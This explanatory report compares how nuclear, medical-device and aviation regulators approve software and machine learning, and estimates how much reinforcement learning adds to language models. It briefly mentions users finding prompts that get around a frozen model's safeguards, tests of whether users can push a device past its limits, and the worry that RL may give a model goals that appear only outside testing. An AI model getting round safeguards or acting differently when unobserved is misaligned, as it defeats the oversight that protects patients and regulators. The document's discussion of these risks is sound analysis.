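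In that request, *License Amendment Request to Reinstate and Apply Risk Informed Completion Time* (2026), Constellation asked for more flexible repair deadlines. Since 2020, Limerick's operators had been able to calculate how long the plant could safely run with certain equipment out of order, instead of always following a fixed deadline. The approval of the digital system brought back fixed deadlines for some functions because Constellation had not yet finished updating the design and its risk model. The new system therefore starts with less flexible deadlines than the old one had, even though its voting rule tolerates failed channels better. Constellation asked to restore the flexible deadlines where the remaining channels could still trigger protection. It excluded eight functions, four of which its risk model didn't cover.

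### Caution or a regulatory barrier

Plants may have been slow to replace analog controls because the old equipment was safer or because the regulator made the alternative too hard. In *Safety-Related Instrumentation and Control Pilot Upgrade*, Hunton, England and colleagues (2023) give the second explanation, writing that regulatory barriers had largely prevented plants from modernizing their main safety systems. The NRC had since removed most of these barriers, but operators still didn't want to be the first to use the new process because the review might go badly or cost too much. The report comes from Idaho National Laboratory, and five of its seven authors worked for Constellation, which wanted the upgrade. They were well placed to know what had discouraged operators, but they also had an interest in blaming the regulator.

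The cost figures partly support their view. At around 45 cents per megawatt-hour, the equipment looks affordable for a plant with two decades left, so the uncertainty of the review may well have mattered more than the price. Constellation also had federal support, which another operator might not get. But Oconee's approval in 2010 shows that approval was possible, and an operator could also have waited because the old equipment worked.

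Hunton and colleagues say the existing safety systems performed "admirably". Their case for replacing them rests mainly on rising maintenance costs and on a digital plant needing fewer people on site. If they are right, the delay probably hurt operators' finances more than it hurt public safety. Judged by what operators would do without the regulator, Limerick's analog controls look more like equipment that was expensive to replace than equipment Constellation preferred for the evidence behind it.

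There were still good reasons to require a diverse backup. The voting calculation shows why four identical channels can't be trusted on their own, and the NRC's review of the modules found gaps in tests that Constellation had presented as thorough. It is less clear whether this level of care had to take so long.

France is a useful comparison because it adopted computers much earlier. From the mid-1980s, starting with Paluel, the French utility EDF used digital protection systems in its 20 reactors of the 1,300-megawatt class. Those reactors have now operated for more than 700 reactor-years, with no publicly known case of a software fault preventing a necessary shutdown. This is good evidence that a country can run digital protection for decades without the disaster critics feared.

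The French experience is weaker evidence about how reliable the software is. If each reactor had averaged one automatic shutdown a year and the protection system had worked every time, the formula for failure-free runs would show with 95% confidence only that the probability of failure is below about 4 in 1,000. If the true figure were 1 in 1,000, there would still be about an even chance of 700 successes in a row, and at that rate the shared fault would cancel nearly all the benefit of having four channels. The French experience therefore supports the view that American plants could have moved to computers sooner, but it does not justify running them without a different kind of backup.

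## Running medical devices on old software

Nuclear engineers worry mainly about accidental faults, because a reactor's protection system usually has no connection to the internet. A hospital scanner sends its images over a network that may also carry staff email, so its software has to withstand attacks as well as work correctly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States. Its rules were first developed to ensure that devices work correctly, and Congress added specific cybersecurity duties only in 2022.

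### Clearance by similarity

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Companies can sell most devices in the lowest class, such as bandages, without a review. Devices in the highest class, such as implanted pacemakers, generally need premarket approval. To get it, the manufacturer has to show that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials. Most devices in between, including CT scanners and infusion pumps, go through a route called 510(k). The FDA "clears" these devices rather than approving them.

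For a 510(k), a manufacturer compares its product with a predicate, a device already legally on the market. Both must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that the new device is at least as safe and effective. A scanner cleared this year might have a predicate from 2020, whose own predicate was from 2014, and so on, sometimes back to devices sold before May 28, 1976, when the modern rules began.

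The comparison saves manufacturers from repeating clinical trials for every model, and it favors designs that hospitals already know. But it gives a new device no more assurance than the first device in the chain of comparisons had. In 2011, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, criticized the route because nobody had systematically assessed the devices that started these chains. Many small changes can also add up to a large difference, as they did for the Boeing 737.

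### A scanner gets a new operating system

After clearance, a manufacturer has to submit a new 510(k) if it makes a major change to the device's intended use, or any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". The effect can be good or bad, so a company that improves how a monitor detects dangerous heart rhythms has to file too. The manufacturer decides whether a change requires a new 510(k). If it decides not to file, it records its reasons, which an FDA inspector can ask to see.

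Companies and the FDA have disagreed over what counts as a significant change. According to the law firm Sidley (2017), the FDA tried to replace its 1997 guidance in 2011, but industry complained that submissions would multiply, and Congress withdrew the new version the following year. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) now gives manufacturers four main questions to answer. A company moving a CT scanner from Windows 10, which is no longer supported, to Windows 11 could use them to decide whether to submit a 510(k).

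The company first has to ask whether the change is made only to strengthen security and affects nothing else. It is upgrading for security, but a new operating system may need new drivers, the small programs that let software control hardware, and may interact badly with code already in the scanner. The FDA uses an operating-system upgrade as an example of a change with unintended effects, so the company probably has to answer no. It must also answer no to the second question, whether the change only restores the scanner to the specification the FDA cleared.

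The third question is about risk. Under Windows 11, the command to end an X-ray exposure might sometimes arrive late, and the patient could receive too much radiation. If the scanner has a separate hardware timer that ends the exposure anyway, the cleared design already controls this risk, and the company may not need a new 510(k). If the company has to add or alter a safeguard to prevent serious harm, it should expect to file one.

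Finally, the company has to consider clinical performance. It can scan test objects with known contents under both systems and compare the images. If the difference could significantly affect what a radiologist sees, the company needs a new clearance. If not, it still has to complete its normal tests, and if any result is unexpected, it has to go through the questions again. It also has to compare the scanner with the version the FDA last cleared, so a series of small changes can together require a submission.

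The company may or may not have to file for a new clearance, because the FDA has no fixed rule for operating systems and says the answer depends on how much the change affects the device. The FDA also tells manufacturers to judge a risk by its severity alone if they can't estimate how likely the harm is, which is often the case with software, as in aviation. This makes filing more likely, since the company can't easily argue that a dangerous fault would be very rare. A new clearance often takes months, and the company can't sell the changed scanner until it has one. Manufacturers can get some planned changes authorized in advance, an option that makers of AI devices use most.

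### Why devices go unpatched

The FDA doesn't have to review every security patch. In one of its examples, a manufacturer removes a vulnerability, confirms that nothing else in the device changes and keeps its analysis on file. It can then release the patch without a new 510(k) submission. Adding encryption and an extra passcode for remote users also needs no submission if it has no other effect. The manufacturer still has to do the analysis and testing, and this advice doesn't cover devices in the highest risk class, which have their own rules.

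A 2023 white paper that the nonprofit MITRE wrote for the FDA gives other reasons why medical devices keep running old software. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used piece of software, a hospital first has to work out which of its devices contain that software, which may mean asking many manufacturers about hundreds or thousands of machines. Each manufacturer then has to write a patch, which its own engineer, the hospital's staff or a contractor has to install. Some old equipment can't run the new software at all. To patch a scanner, the hospital also has to take it out of use, when patients may be waiting for it.

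Hospitals also buy equipment on fixed schedules, and a new model may mean retraining staff. A poorly funded hospital may have to choose between an insecure device and not offering the service. When a richer hospital replaces its old machine, the machine may go to a smaller hospital that is less able to protect it.

MITRE uses an international regulators' definition of a *legacy device*, one that "cannot be reasonably protected against current cybersecurity threats". Age isn't part of the definition, and hospitals sometimes buy new devices that already meet it. But in practice age and legacy status are closely related, because medical hardware lasts 10 to 30 years and Microsoft supports an ordinary edition of Windows for much less time. The last column of the table assumes that a hospital buys a scanner three years after its operating system was released and keeps it for 20 years.

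| Operating system | Released | End of ordinary support | Years the scanner runs without support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows XP | October 2001 | April 2014 | about 10½ |
| Windows 7 | October 2009 | January 2020 | about 13 |
| Windows 10 | July 2015 | October 2025 | about 13 |

Microsoft sells a few extra years of updates and supports some special editions for equipment makers for longer, which can narrow the gap. But to stay within the ordinary support period, the hospital would have to upgrade or replace the scanner after seven to ten years, even though the hardware might last another decade.

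### WannaCry and the missing count

On May 12, 2017, a program called WannaCry began encrypting files on computers around the world and demanding payment to unlock them. It spread between computers through a flaw in Windows, without anyone having to open a file. According to the National Audit Office, which checks British government spending, the attack disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and some other services. It also infected about 600 other NHS organizations, mostly family doctors' practices. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The NHS also counted 1,220 infected pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1% of the total. That count excludes machines that hospitals disconnected as a precaution.

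WannaCry is better evidence of the danger of not installing updates than of the danger of running unsupported software. Microsoft had released a fix in March 2017, two months before the attack, and most of the infected NHS computers ran Windows 7, which was still supported. Health officials had warned trusts to install the fix. Computers running Windows XP were in a worse position, because Microsoft made a fix for them freely available only after the attack had begun.

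FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) also cites a 2020 attack on a German hospital that forced it to divert patients. One woman died after a longer ambulance journey, but prosecutors concluded that they could not show the delay had caused her death. Most recorded harm has come from late or cancelled care, and there seems to be no publicly confirmed death from an attack on a medical device itself.

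Nobody has a reliable count of how many vulnerable devices hospitals use. In September 2022, the FBI warned that 53% of connected medical and other internet-linked devices in hospitals had known critical vulnerabilities, a figure it took from a security company's research. Claroty's more recent figure, that 14% of devices run on unsupported operating systems, also comes from a company that sells protection. The two figures can't show a trend because they measure different things, since a device with a known vulnerability may run on a supported system. A 2023 review by the US health department reported that 96% of hospitals said they had outdated systems or software with known vulnerabilities, but a hospital with one old computer counts the same as one with hundreds.

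MITRE found in 2023 that neither hospitals nor regulators had valid and reliable data on legacy devices in the United States. It recommended a pilot project to collect such data, including the cost of protecting and replacing each device. Most published figures still come from security companies, which have a commercial interest in high numbers, so the figures are best read as rough indications.

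### New duties that old devices escape

According to the FDA, Congress added section 524B to the main law on medical devices in December 2022, and the section took effect in March 2023. It covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets the connection requirement broadly and counts a device with a USB port as able to connect.

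A manufacturer that applies to sell such a device must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the sale. It must also have processes to keep the device secure and supply updates on a regular cycle, or as soon as possible for the most dangerous flaws. Finally, it must list the device's software components, including those from other companies. The list helps with groups of flaws like URGENT/11 and SweynTooth, which were in code that many manufacturers had built into their products. These flaws act like a common-cause failure across brands, so a hospital can't avoid them by buying from two suppliers that use the same code.

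The duties in section 524B fall on whoever submits an application. If the FDA cleared a scanner in 2015 and the manufacturer has made only minor changes since, no new application is needed, so the manufacturer does not have to submit a plan or list of components. The FDA can still act against an older device that proves dangerous, for instance through a recall, but only after someone has found a problem.

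If moving an older scanner to Windows 11 needs a new 510(k), the law's duties apply to that scanner for the first time. The FDA asks for less documentation when a change is unlikely to affect security, such as a new sterilization method, but a new operating system would probably not qualify. The law therefore raises the cost of approving an upgrade that would restore security support, and some manufacturers may decide not to upgrade old scanners. Congress could have applied the duties to every device in service, but some manufacturers no longer exist, and some hospitals would have lost equipment they couldn't afford to replace.

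The FDA's February 2026 guidance didn't close this gap. The agency issued it under a procedure for minor changes and clarifications, according to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026). The guidance replaced references to an old quality rule with references to its successor, according to *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* (Al-Faruque, 2026). For devices already in hospitals, the FDA mostly offers advice, such as recommending that manufacturers tell buyers when support will end and have a process for handing over the risk.

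The guidance limits how far a new device can rely on an old one. Suppose a manufacturer seeks clearance for nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed against a recently discovered threat. The FDA may ask for more data, and if the data is inadequate, it would probably refuse to find the software equivalent to its predicate. Hospitals could keep using the predicate, even if it had the same weakness. The agency is stricter with the new product because it can still keep that product off the market, while removing a working alarm system from a ward could harm patients.

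MITRE's recommendations for the older devices depend mostly on cooperation. They include standard contract terms on who fixes what and for how long, a study of how to share information about vulnerabilities, and help from large hospitals for small ones. These measures would probably make old devices easier to manage, but they neither require anyone to replace a device nor fund replacements.

### How a machine becomes less secure without changing

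A scanner's long, clean record is good evidence that accidental faults will stay rare, as long as the software, the patients and the network stay much the same. An attacker breaks this assumption by choosing what the scanner receives. Suppose one message in a billion crashes a device that receives one message a second. By accident, the crash happens about once in 32 years, which most engineers would accept. An attacker who knows which message causes it can send that message every second. Some of the IBM faults that were too rare to be worth fixing for reliability could have been useful to an attacker.

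Knowledge of such flaws accumulates, while an unsupported device keeps all of them. Suppose the scanner has 20 flaws that an attacker could use, and that each year there is a 2% chance that someone finds and publishes any given one. The chance that none is public after t years is

(0.98^t)^20 = 0.98^(20t)

This chance is 67% after one year, 13% after five and under 2% after ten. The 20 and the 2% are invented, but the chance falls over time for any values above zero, and faster if attackers' tools improve. The FDA expects vulnerabilities to become easier to exploit over a device's life. It also considers the likelihood of an attack impossible to calculate from historical data or modeling, so a limit such as 10⁻⁴ failures per demand has no equivalent here. A frozen AI model would be in a similar position once its developer stopped maintaining it, because users could keep finding prompts that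 get around its safeguards.

Going back to an older version of software carries an added risk when the system has attackers. Airlines made the A320 safer by returning to software L103+, because the newer version was vulnerable to solar particles. The FDA advises device makers to prevent such a return unless safety absolutely requires it, because attackers can exploit weaknesses that a later version has fixed.

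Patching keeps a device secure but weakens the evidence from its operating record. If 100 scanners run continuously for ten years on the same software without a failure, their 8.8 million hours are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the manufacturer patches them every month, only the hours since the last patch count under Littlewood's conservative rule. That is at most 73,000 hours, which makes the upper limit on the failure rate about 120 times higher. The manufacturer could keep more of the record by showing that a patch didn't affect the X-ray controls, but that's hard when the clinical program and the operating system are intertwined.

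A hospital can avoid the choice by leaving the scanner unchanged and putting it behind a firewall that lets it communicate only with the image archive, so flaws in its operating system are harder to exploit. This helps a great deal, but malware can still reach the scanner through an engineer's laptop or a USB stick, and somebody has to maintain the firewall for as long as the scanner is in use.

Manufacturers could also design devices so that the operating system and clinical software can be replaced separately. MITRE recommends research into such modular devices and into efficient ways to show that replacing one module leaves the essential performance unchanged. A hospital could then get a supported operating system every few years and keep the clinical program with its long record, though this would not help with scanners already in hospitals.

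## How aviation and medical regulators admit machine learning

A scanner's clinical program may be a trained model. By June 2026, the FDA had authorized about 1,450 medical devices that use AI, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most went through the 510(k) route. Aviation regulators are still writing their rules for machine learning, because the usual way of approving flight software depends on people having written the program's rules line by line, and nobody writes a trained model's rules that way.

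### Why nobody can trace a trained network

Under DO-178C, developers link each piece of code to a written requirement. A neural network could be used to find the runway in pictures from an aircraft's camera, similar to a landing aid that EASA has studied with the company Daedalean. The overall requirement is easy to write, since the network must report the runway's position to within a certain margin. But nobody can refine that requirement into code, because nobody can write down which patterns of pixels make up a runway at dusk in the rain. Developers instead train the network on many labelled pictures, adjusting its parameters until its outputs match the labels.

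The program that runs the network is short. It multiplies numbers by parameters, adds the results, replaces negative sums with zero, and repeats. Engineers can trace every line to a requirement such as "multiply these two lists". But the parameters determine whether the network finds the runway, and engineers cannot trace any individual parameter's value to a requirement.

Coverage testing doesn't help either, because a single picture makes the program execute nearly every line, whatever the picture shows. The one recurring decision, whether a sum is negative, will also come out both ways on that picture. The tests could therefore reach full MC/DC coverage almost at once without showing whether the network recognizes runways.

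In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledged that the behavior of machine-learning systems may be hard to describe fully by breaking down requirements. It added that a model's behavior can't be separated from the data and learning process that produced it.

### What learning assurance asks for

EASA's replacement is *learning assurance*, which is evidence about the data and the training. In a 2021 paper quoted by Aviation Today (2021), the agency's main concern was generalization, or whether a system trained on a sample of data performs adequately on data it has never seen.

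Developers first describe the conditions in which the model will work, its operational design domain. For the runway finder, these might be time of day, visibility, distance, approach angle, runway surface and weather. Five levels of each give 15,625 combinations, and ten pictures of each combination would make about 156,000 pictures. Inspectors can then check which combinations the data lacks, but not whether it covers a factor that nobody listed, such as a taxiway that looks like a runway. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), a preprint, points out that EASA gives developers no further guidance on how to define these conditions.

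Next, developers collect and label the data, check that it represents real operation, and divide it into three parts. They use one part to train the model and another to choose between versions. They leave the third, the test set, untouched until the end, because the more networks a team tries on the same pictures, the more likely it is that one passes by luck. A network that fails on one picture in 1,000 has a 1% chance of getting through 4,600 pictures without an error. If a team tries 20 such networks on the same pictures and their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%.

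The developers also record the network's design, the training settings and the version of the data, so that others could repeat the training. They test the trained model for accuracy and robustness, meaning that a small change in the input, such as one caused by a dirty lens, shouldn't greatly change the answer. Then they convert the model to run on the flight computer, which may store each parameter in 8 bits instead of 32. Rounding can change some answers, so they must verify the converted model too. Independent reviewers check the data and the learning, and engineers test the complete system against its requirements.

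If too much uncertainty remains, designers can make the system depend less on the model, for instance by adding a monitor or an independent backup. They will often need to. If a model makes no errors on 46,000 independent pictures, we can be 99% confident that its error rate is below one in 10,000. That may be good enough for a landing aid that a pilot can check, but it's nowhere near one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

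### EASA's order of work

EASA has addressed machine learning in stages, by training method and by how much the system does without people. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems cooperate with them, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no real-time human intervention.

| EASA document | Date | Methods covered | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | An initial set of machine-learning methods | 1 and 2 |
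| NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | Supervised and unsupervised learning | 1 and 2 |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Adds 3 |

The concept papers are guidance that companies can use until there are rules. EASA wrote a first draft of the rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Supervised learning uses labelled examples, and unsupervised learning finds patterns in data without labels. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that EASA would later extend the framework to reinforcement learning, generative AI (models that produce new text or images) and systems based on written knowledge.

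EASA gives a practical reason for working in stages. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA said it was covering an initial set of techniques and would add more advanced ones as its program progressed. EASA described the NPA as a "flexible and solid foundation for future adaptation", according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2026). This is a reason to start with easier cases, not a finding that reinforcement learning is unsafe.

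There is probably a technical reason too. With supervised learning, inspectors can examine a fixed set of data before training starts. With reinforcement learning, the model produces its own data by acting, usually in a simulator, and the data changes as the model improves, so inspectors have to judge the simulator and the reward instead. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an existing method for building safety arguments about machine learning so that it covers reinforcement learning, and demonstrates it on a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without hitting anything.

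EASA also announced a second proposal for 2026. Its purpose is to apply the general framework to the regulations for particular areas of aviation, not to bring in reinforcement learning. EASA's September paper lists the first proposal and the June concept paper among the agency's recent work but not the second proposal, so that proposal was probably still pending.

EASA turned to reinforcement learning sooner than the NPA suggested. EASA (2026) published Proposed Issue 03 on June 3, less than seven months after the NPA, and took comments until August 12. It is still draft guidance, so a company can't rely on it as it could on a rule. EASA's announcement mentions reinforcement learning but not generative AI. The agency probably took up reinforcement learning first because of what the industry wanted to build and what its own engineers knew how to assess, rather than because it worries less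 about reinforcement learning than about language models.

A language model without RL would therefore gain little from EASA's order. The NPA would still exclude it because it is generative. Learning assurance would also be hard to apply. A pretraining set may contain trillions of words, far too many to check for quality one by one, and nobody could list the operational design domain of an assistant that answers any question.

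The 2024 concept paper contains a closer parallel to the non-RL tier. In it, EASA noted that aviation's high safety standards were pushing some applicants towards knowledge-based AI, in which people write the facts and rules. These companies apparently chose an older technique because they could produce better evidence for it.

### Models that stop learning

In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA distinguished learned AI, whose parameters stay fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing while it operates. The FAA planned to treat them differently and to begin with simpler, lower-risk uses.

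A frozen model is much easier to approve because it is a single, fixed version. Inspectors test it, airlines install it on every aircraft, and if it turns out to be faulty they can return to the previous version, as they did with the A320. If 1,000 aircraft each carried a system that kept learning, there would soon be 1,000 different systems, none exactly the same as the one tested. Under Littlewood's conservative rule, the count of failure-free hours would restart at zero whenever a system changed. EASA's early guidance covered models that developers freeze before approval.

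A frozen model can still be inaccurate, and it can become less accurate as conditions change. A model trained to find runways may perform worse after an airport repaints its markings, even though its parameters are the same. EASA therefore wants operators to watch for changes in the data and for falling performance after approval.

The FAA's distinction also doesn't depend on whether a model was trained with RL. A developer can train a language model with outcome-based RL for months and then freeze it, and the parameters of most commercial language models don't change while they answer users. A regulator who accepted only frozen models would therefore admit many RL-trained ones.

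Industry committees from SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe have been writing a joint standard for developing aviation systems that use machine learning, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. It is meant to do for trained models what DO-178C does for ordinary flight software, starting with models that learn before they enter service. EASA described the standard as still in progress in 2024, and the agency's September 2026 overview doesn't cite a finished version. Until one exists, applicants largely have to agree with the regulator, project by project, on what evidence will be enough.

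### Changes the FDA approves in advance

A manufacturer may want to replace a frozen model with an improved one. Each significant change to a medical device normally needs a new clearance. In 2019, the FDA proposed an exception for AI, the predetermined change control plan, and in December 2022 Congress wrote it into law for devices generally. The manufacturer's original application describes the planned changes, the tests each must pass, and the risks each could bring. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

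The plan for UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, shows how detailed such plans can be. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists five categories of change from the application, though it gives the total as six. UpDoc may, for example, change the default target range for blood sugar, add newly approved insulins, support another language, or take readings from a new kind of glucose monitor. The app must pass every automated software test. Readings from a new source must match manually entered values exactly, and the app must make no unit conversion errors. No change may alter the core clinical decisions, and the app must keep calculating doses by fixed rules, so that the same inputs always give the same dose.

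UpDoc needs a new clearance for any significant change outside the plan, and selling the changed app without one would be illegal. The company therefore has a reason to write a broad plan, while the FDA has a reason to keep it narrow.

Few makers of AI devices seem to have used the option so far. One likely reason is that a manufacturer has to know, before its first sale, what it will want to change and how it will test the change. That is feasible for a new insulin but much harder for a model that doesn't exist yet. None of UpDoc's published categories mentions replacing the software that talks with the patient.

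### Whether the FDA has cleared a language model

On June 10, 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the FDA did not appear to have authorized any device with generative AI. Fifteen days later, according to the law firm McGuireWoods, UpDoc announced clearance for what it called the first medical software to use patient-facing large language models. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, titled its article *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), but acknowledged in the text that the announcement might concern a different clearance.

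The FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc on December 23, 2025, as a prescription product that calculates drug doses. Patients can report their blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or chat to the app's UpDoc Agent, and the app works out insulin instructions from a protocol set by the patient's clinician. If a patient reports a symptom that the protocol doesn't cover, the app locks and tells them to seek medical attention. The FDA's decision summary relies on software tests and on studies of whether people could use the app safely. It lists no clinical study and doesn't name a language model.

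The evidence that the device contains a language model comes from the company and the press. Innolitics cites a 2024 report that UpDoc's technology used several language models, including GPT-4. Most likely, the FDA did clear a device containing a language model, six months before the Congressional Research Service wrote, and researchers who relied on the FDA's published documents could not have known. "Clearance" also means different things in the two accounts. The FDA cleared a dose calculator that patients can talk to, and its public record does not show that it assessed a language model's medical judgment.

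Keeping the model from setting the dose doesn't remove every risk. Suppose the clinician's rule is to raise the dose if the average of three morning readings is above 130. A patient's readings are 118, 118 and 118, but the software transcribes the last one as 180. The recorded average is about 139, so even a calculator that works perfectly raises the dose. Somebody therefore has to test how accurately the software records what patients say, or have the patient confirm each number.

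Another company, RecovryAI, received the FDA's breakthrough designation in March 2026 for a generative AI application that patients use. The designation gives a company closer contact with the agency during development and faster review, but doesn't authorize it to sell the product.

### What the FDA proposed in August 2026

On August 18, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that contains 26 questions and is open for comment until October 19. The agency stresses on its page for the paper that it is neither guidance nor a change of policy. Formal policy could be months or years away, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

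The FDA would grade risk on two scales. One measures how independently a function acts, from giving information to telling someone what to do, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other measures how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), suggesting a skin cream for poison ivy ranks low, while advising a patient on changing an insulin dose ranks high, though both only give advice. Among functions that act alone, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction doesn't lower its grade.

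The FDA wants testing to target the finished product "and not the foundation model standing alone". A foundation model is a general model, such as GPT-4, that other companies build on. The paper proposes ten kinds of test. Three cover safety, including whether the device recognizes an emergency and whether users can persuade it to exceed its limits. Four cover clinical skill, two cover consistency across rephrased questions and groups of patients, and one covers devices that carry out tasks over several steps. A manufacturer might then have to confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example by running the device in a hospital without showing staff its answers, or by conducting a prospective study.

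In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), an expert on device regulation at a law firm, identifies the same gap that aviation has. A manufacturer should derive its pass marks from its design requirements, but the paper doesn't discuss how to write requirements for a device whose outputs vary. Lenz thinks this question should have come before the others. She is also skeptical of the paper's suggestion that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, because in her experience the agency has been reluctant to make that trade. Innolitics welcomes the idea, which would also lower costs for its clients.

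Another difficulty is that the underlying model's developer may update it while the device manufacturer changes nothing. The FDA asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to this, for instance through contracts or technical controls. Innolitics has proposed rerunning the tests every night, but small changes are hard to detect without many cases. A device that gets 1% of answers wrong makes about 10 errors on 1,000 new cases. If an update raises the error rate to 1.5%, it makes about 15, but an unchanged device would also make 15 or more about one night in twelve. With 10,000 new cases, the expected number rises from 100 to 150, and an unchanged device would almost never make that many errors by chance.

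The FDA also suggests that model makers could voluntarily file confidential information about a model's design, training data and known failures, along with a promise to give notice of updates. Device manufacturers could then refer to that file with the model maker's permission. The agency sees limited incentive for model makers to disclose this information, and asks what would make such files useful.

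### What these precedents support

EASA's staging is a precedent for letting some training methods into safety-critical use before others. But the wait can end as soon as regulators know how to judge the evidence. Reinforcement learning entered EASA's draft guidance within seven months of the NPA. Supporters of a non-RL tier would need a different argument to keep RL out permanently.

The FDA's proposal does not rank models by how they were trained. The agency says it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". An RL-trained model that only records blood sugar could rank low on the grid, while a non-RL model that prescribed drugs on its own could rank near the top. This is reasonable for a regulator concerned with harm to patients from a particular use. It is less suited to the worry behind the non-RL tier, that RL may give a model goals that appear only outside testing.

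Neither regulator has found that models trained without reinforcement learning (RL) are safe, or that models trained with it are unsafe. A non-RL supplier could still use a confidential file to state that it had used no outcome-based RL and would give notice before changing that. An RL developer could make an equally good promise about updates in its own file, and the device manufacturer would have to pass the same tests either way.

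## How far a model without reinforcement learning falls behind

A device maker that builds on a model without outcome-based RL has to pass the same tests with a weaker model. The size of the gap is uncertain, because developers usually change several things at once between models and publish little about RL, including how much computing they use for it.

### RL's share of the computing

The best public figures come from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that released the Olmo 3 models with their data and training code. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, counted the GPU hours (one GPU hour is one AI chip used for one hour) that each stage took. The larger reasoning model, Olmo 3 32B Think, has 32 billion parameters and took about 1.2 million GPU hours, of which pretraining used 86% and reinforcement learning 8%.

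RL used 17% of the whole project's computing, excluding the computing used to write synthetic training data. For every hour of RL that went into a released model, the team used about 11 more on experiments and failed runs, compared with about two for pretraining. Most of the RL hours went into writing attempts at problems, and each attempt averaged more than 10,000 tokens.

GPU hours also overstate RL's share of the arithmetic, because chips sit idle more often in RL than in pretraining. Epoch AI, a research group, assumes that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining and 5–20% in RL. At the midpoints, RL's 8% of the GPU hours is about 4% of the arithmetic.

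Other developers have used far more compute for reinforcement learning (RL). Cursor, which makes a coding tool, says in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it used more compute after pretraining than during it. Two estimates by the analysts Kourabi and Patel, in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), are at the low end. At the high end, the philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a November 2025 preprint, reads xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 as suggesting that RL took about as much compute as pretraining.

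| Model | Compute after pretraining, relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | likely under 5% | analysts' estimate |
| Qwen models (January 2026) | about 5% | analysts' estimate |
| Olmo 3 32B Think (2025) | about 9%, RL only | developer's measured hours |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | about 100% | Ord's reading of a launch chart |
| Composer 1.5 (February 2026) | over 100% | developer's statement |

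In late 2025, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to using as much compute for RL as for pretraining, but not quite there. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimated that if RL compute grew tenfold every few months, it would reach the limit of what developers can spend on training within perhaps a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year.

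Spending a large share of the training budget on RL doesn't necessarily bring a large benefit. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) examined how best to divide a fixed budget between pretraining and RL. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. With a small budget, RL couldn't make up for poor pretraining. The model was 1,600 times smaller than the larger Olmo, so the percentages may not carry over, but the result suggests that leaving out RL sacrifices more performance as pretraining improves.

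### RL, longer reasoning and newer pretraining

When a new reasoning model beats an older chatbot, the gain can come from RL itself, from the longer reasoning the new model writes before it answers, or from newer pretraining on more or better data. A non-RL tier would lose whatever RL adds directly. It could use newer pretraining freely, so any gap in pretraining would come from a smaller budget rather than from the lack of RL. It is less clear how much of the gain from longer reasoning it would keep, because a non-RL model could write at length but might not benefit from doing so.

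Ord separated the first two by comparing a pair of Anthropic models. He took Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the reasoning model and assumed that Anthropic had built it from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Users can let the reasoning model write more or fewer tokens, and on the tests Ord used, each tenfold increase in length added roughly the same number of points. He then compared the older model's score with this trend at the same length. The difference is what RL adds at equal length, and the rest of the gain comes from writing more.

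| Test | Gain from RL at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Longer reasoning's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, for example, 28 of the 34 points gained (82%) came from reasoning up to 30 times as long. If Claude 3.7 also had newer pretraining, the figures in the RL column are too high, which would strengthen Ord's conclusion. A straight trend can't continue up to a score of 100%, but Ord found that RL still accounted for the smaller part of the gain with curved trends.

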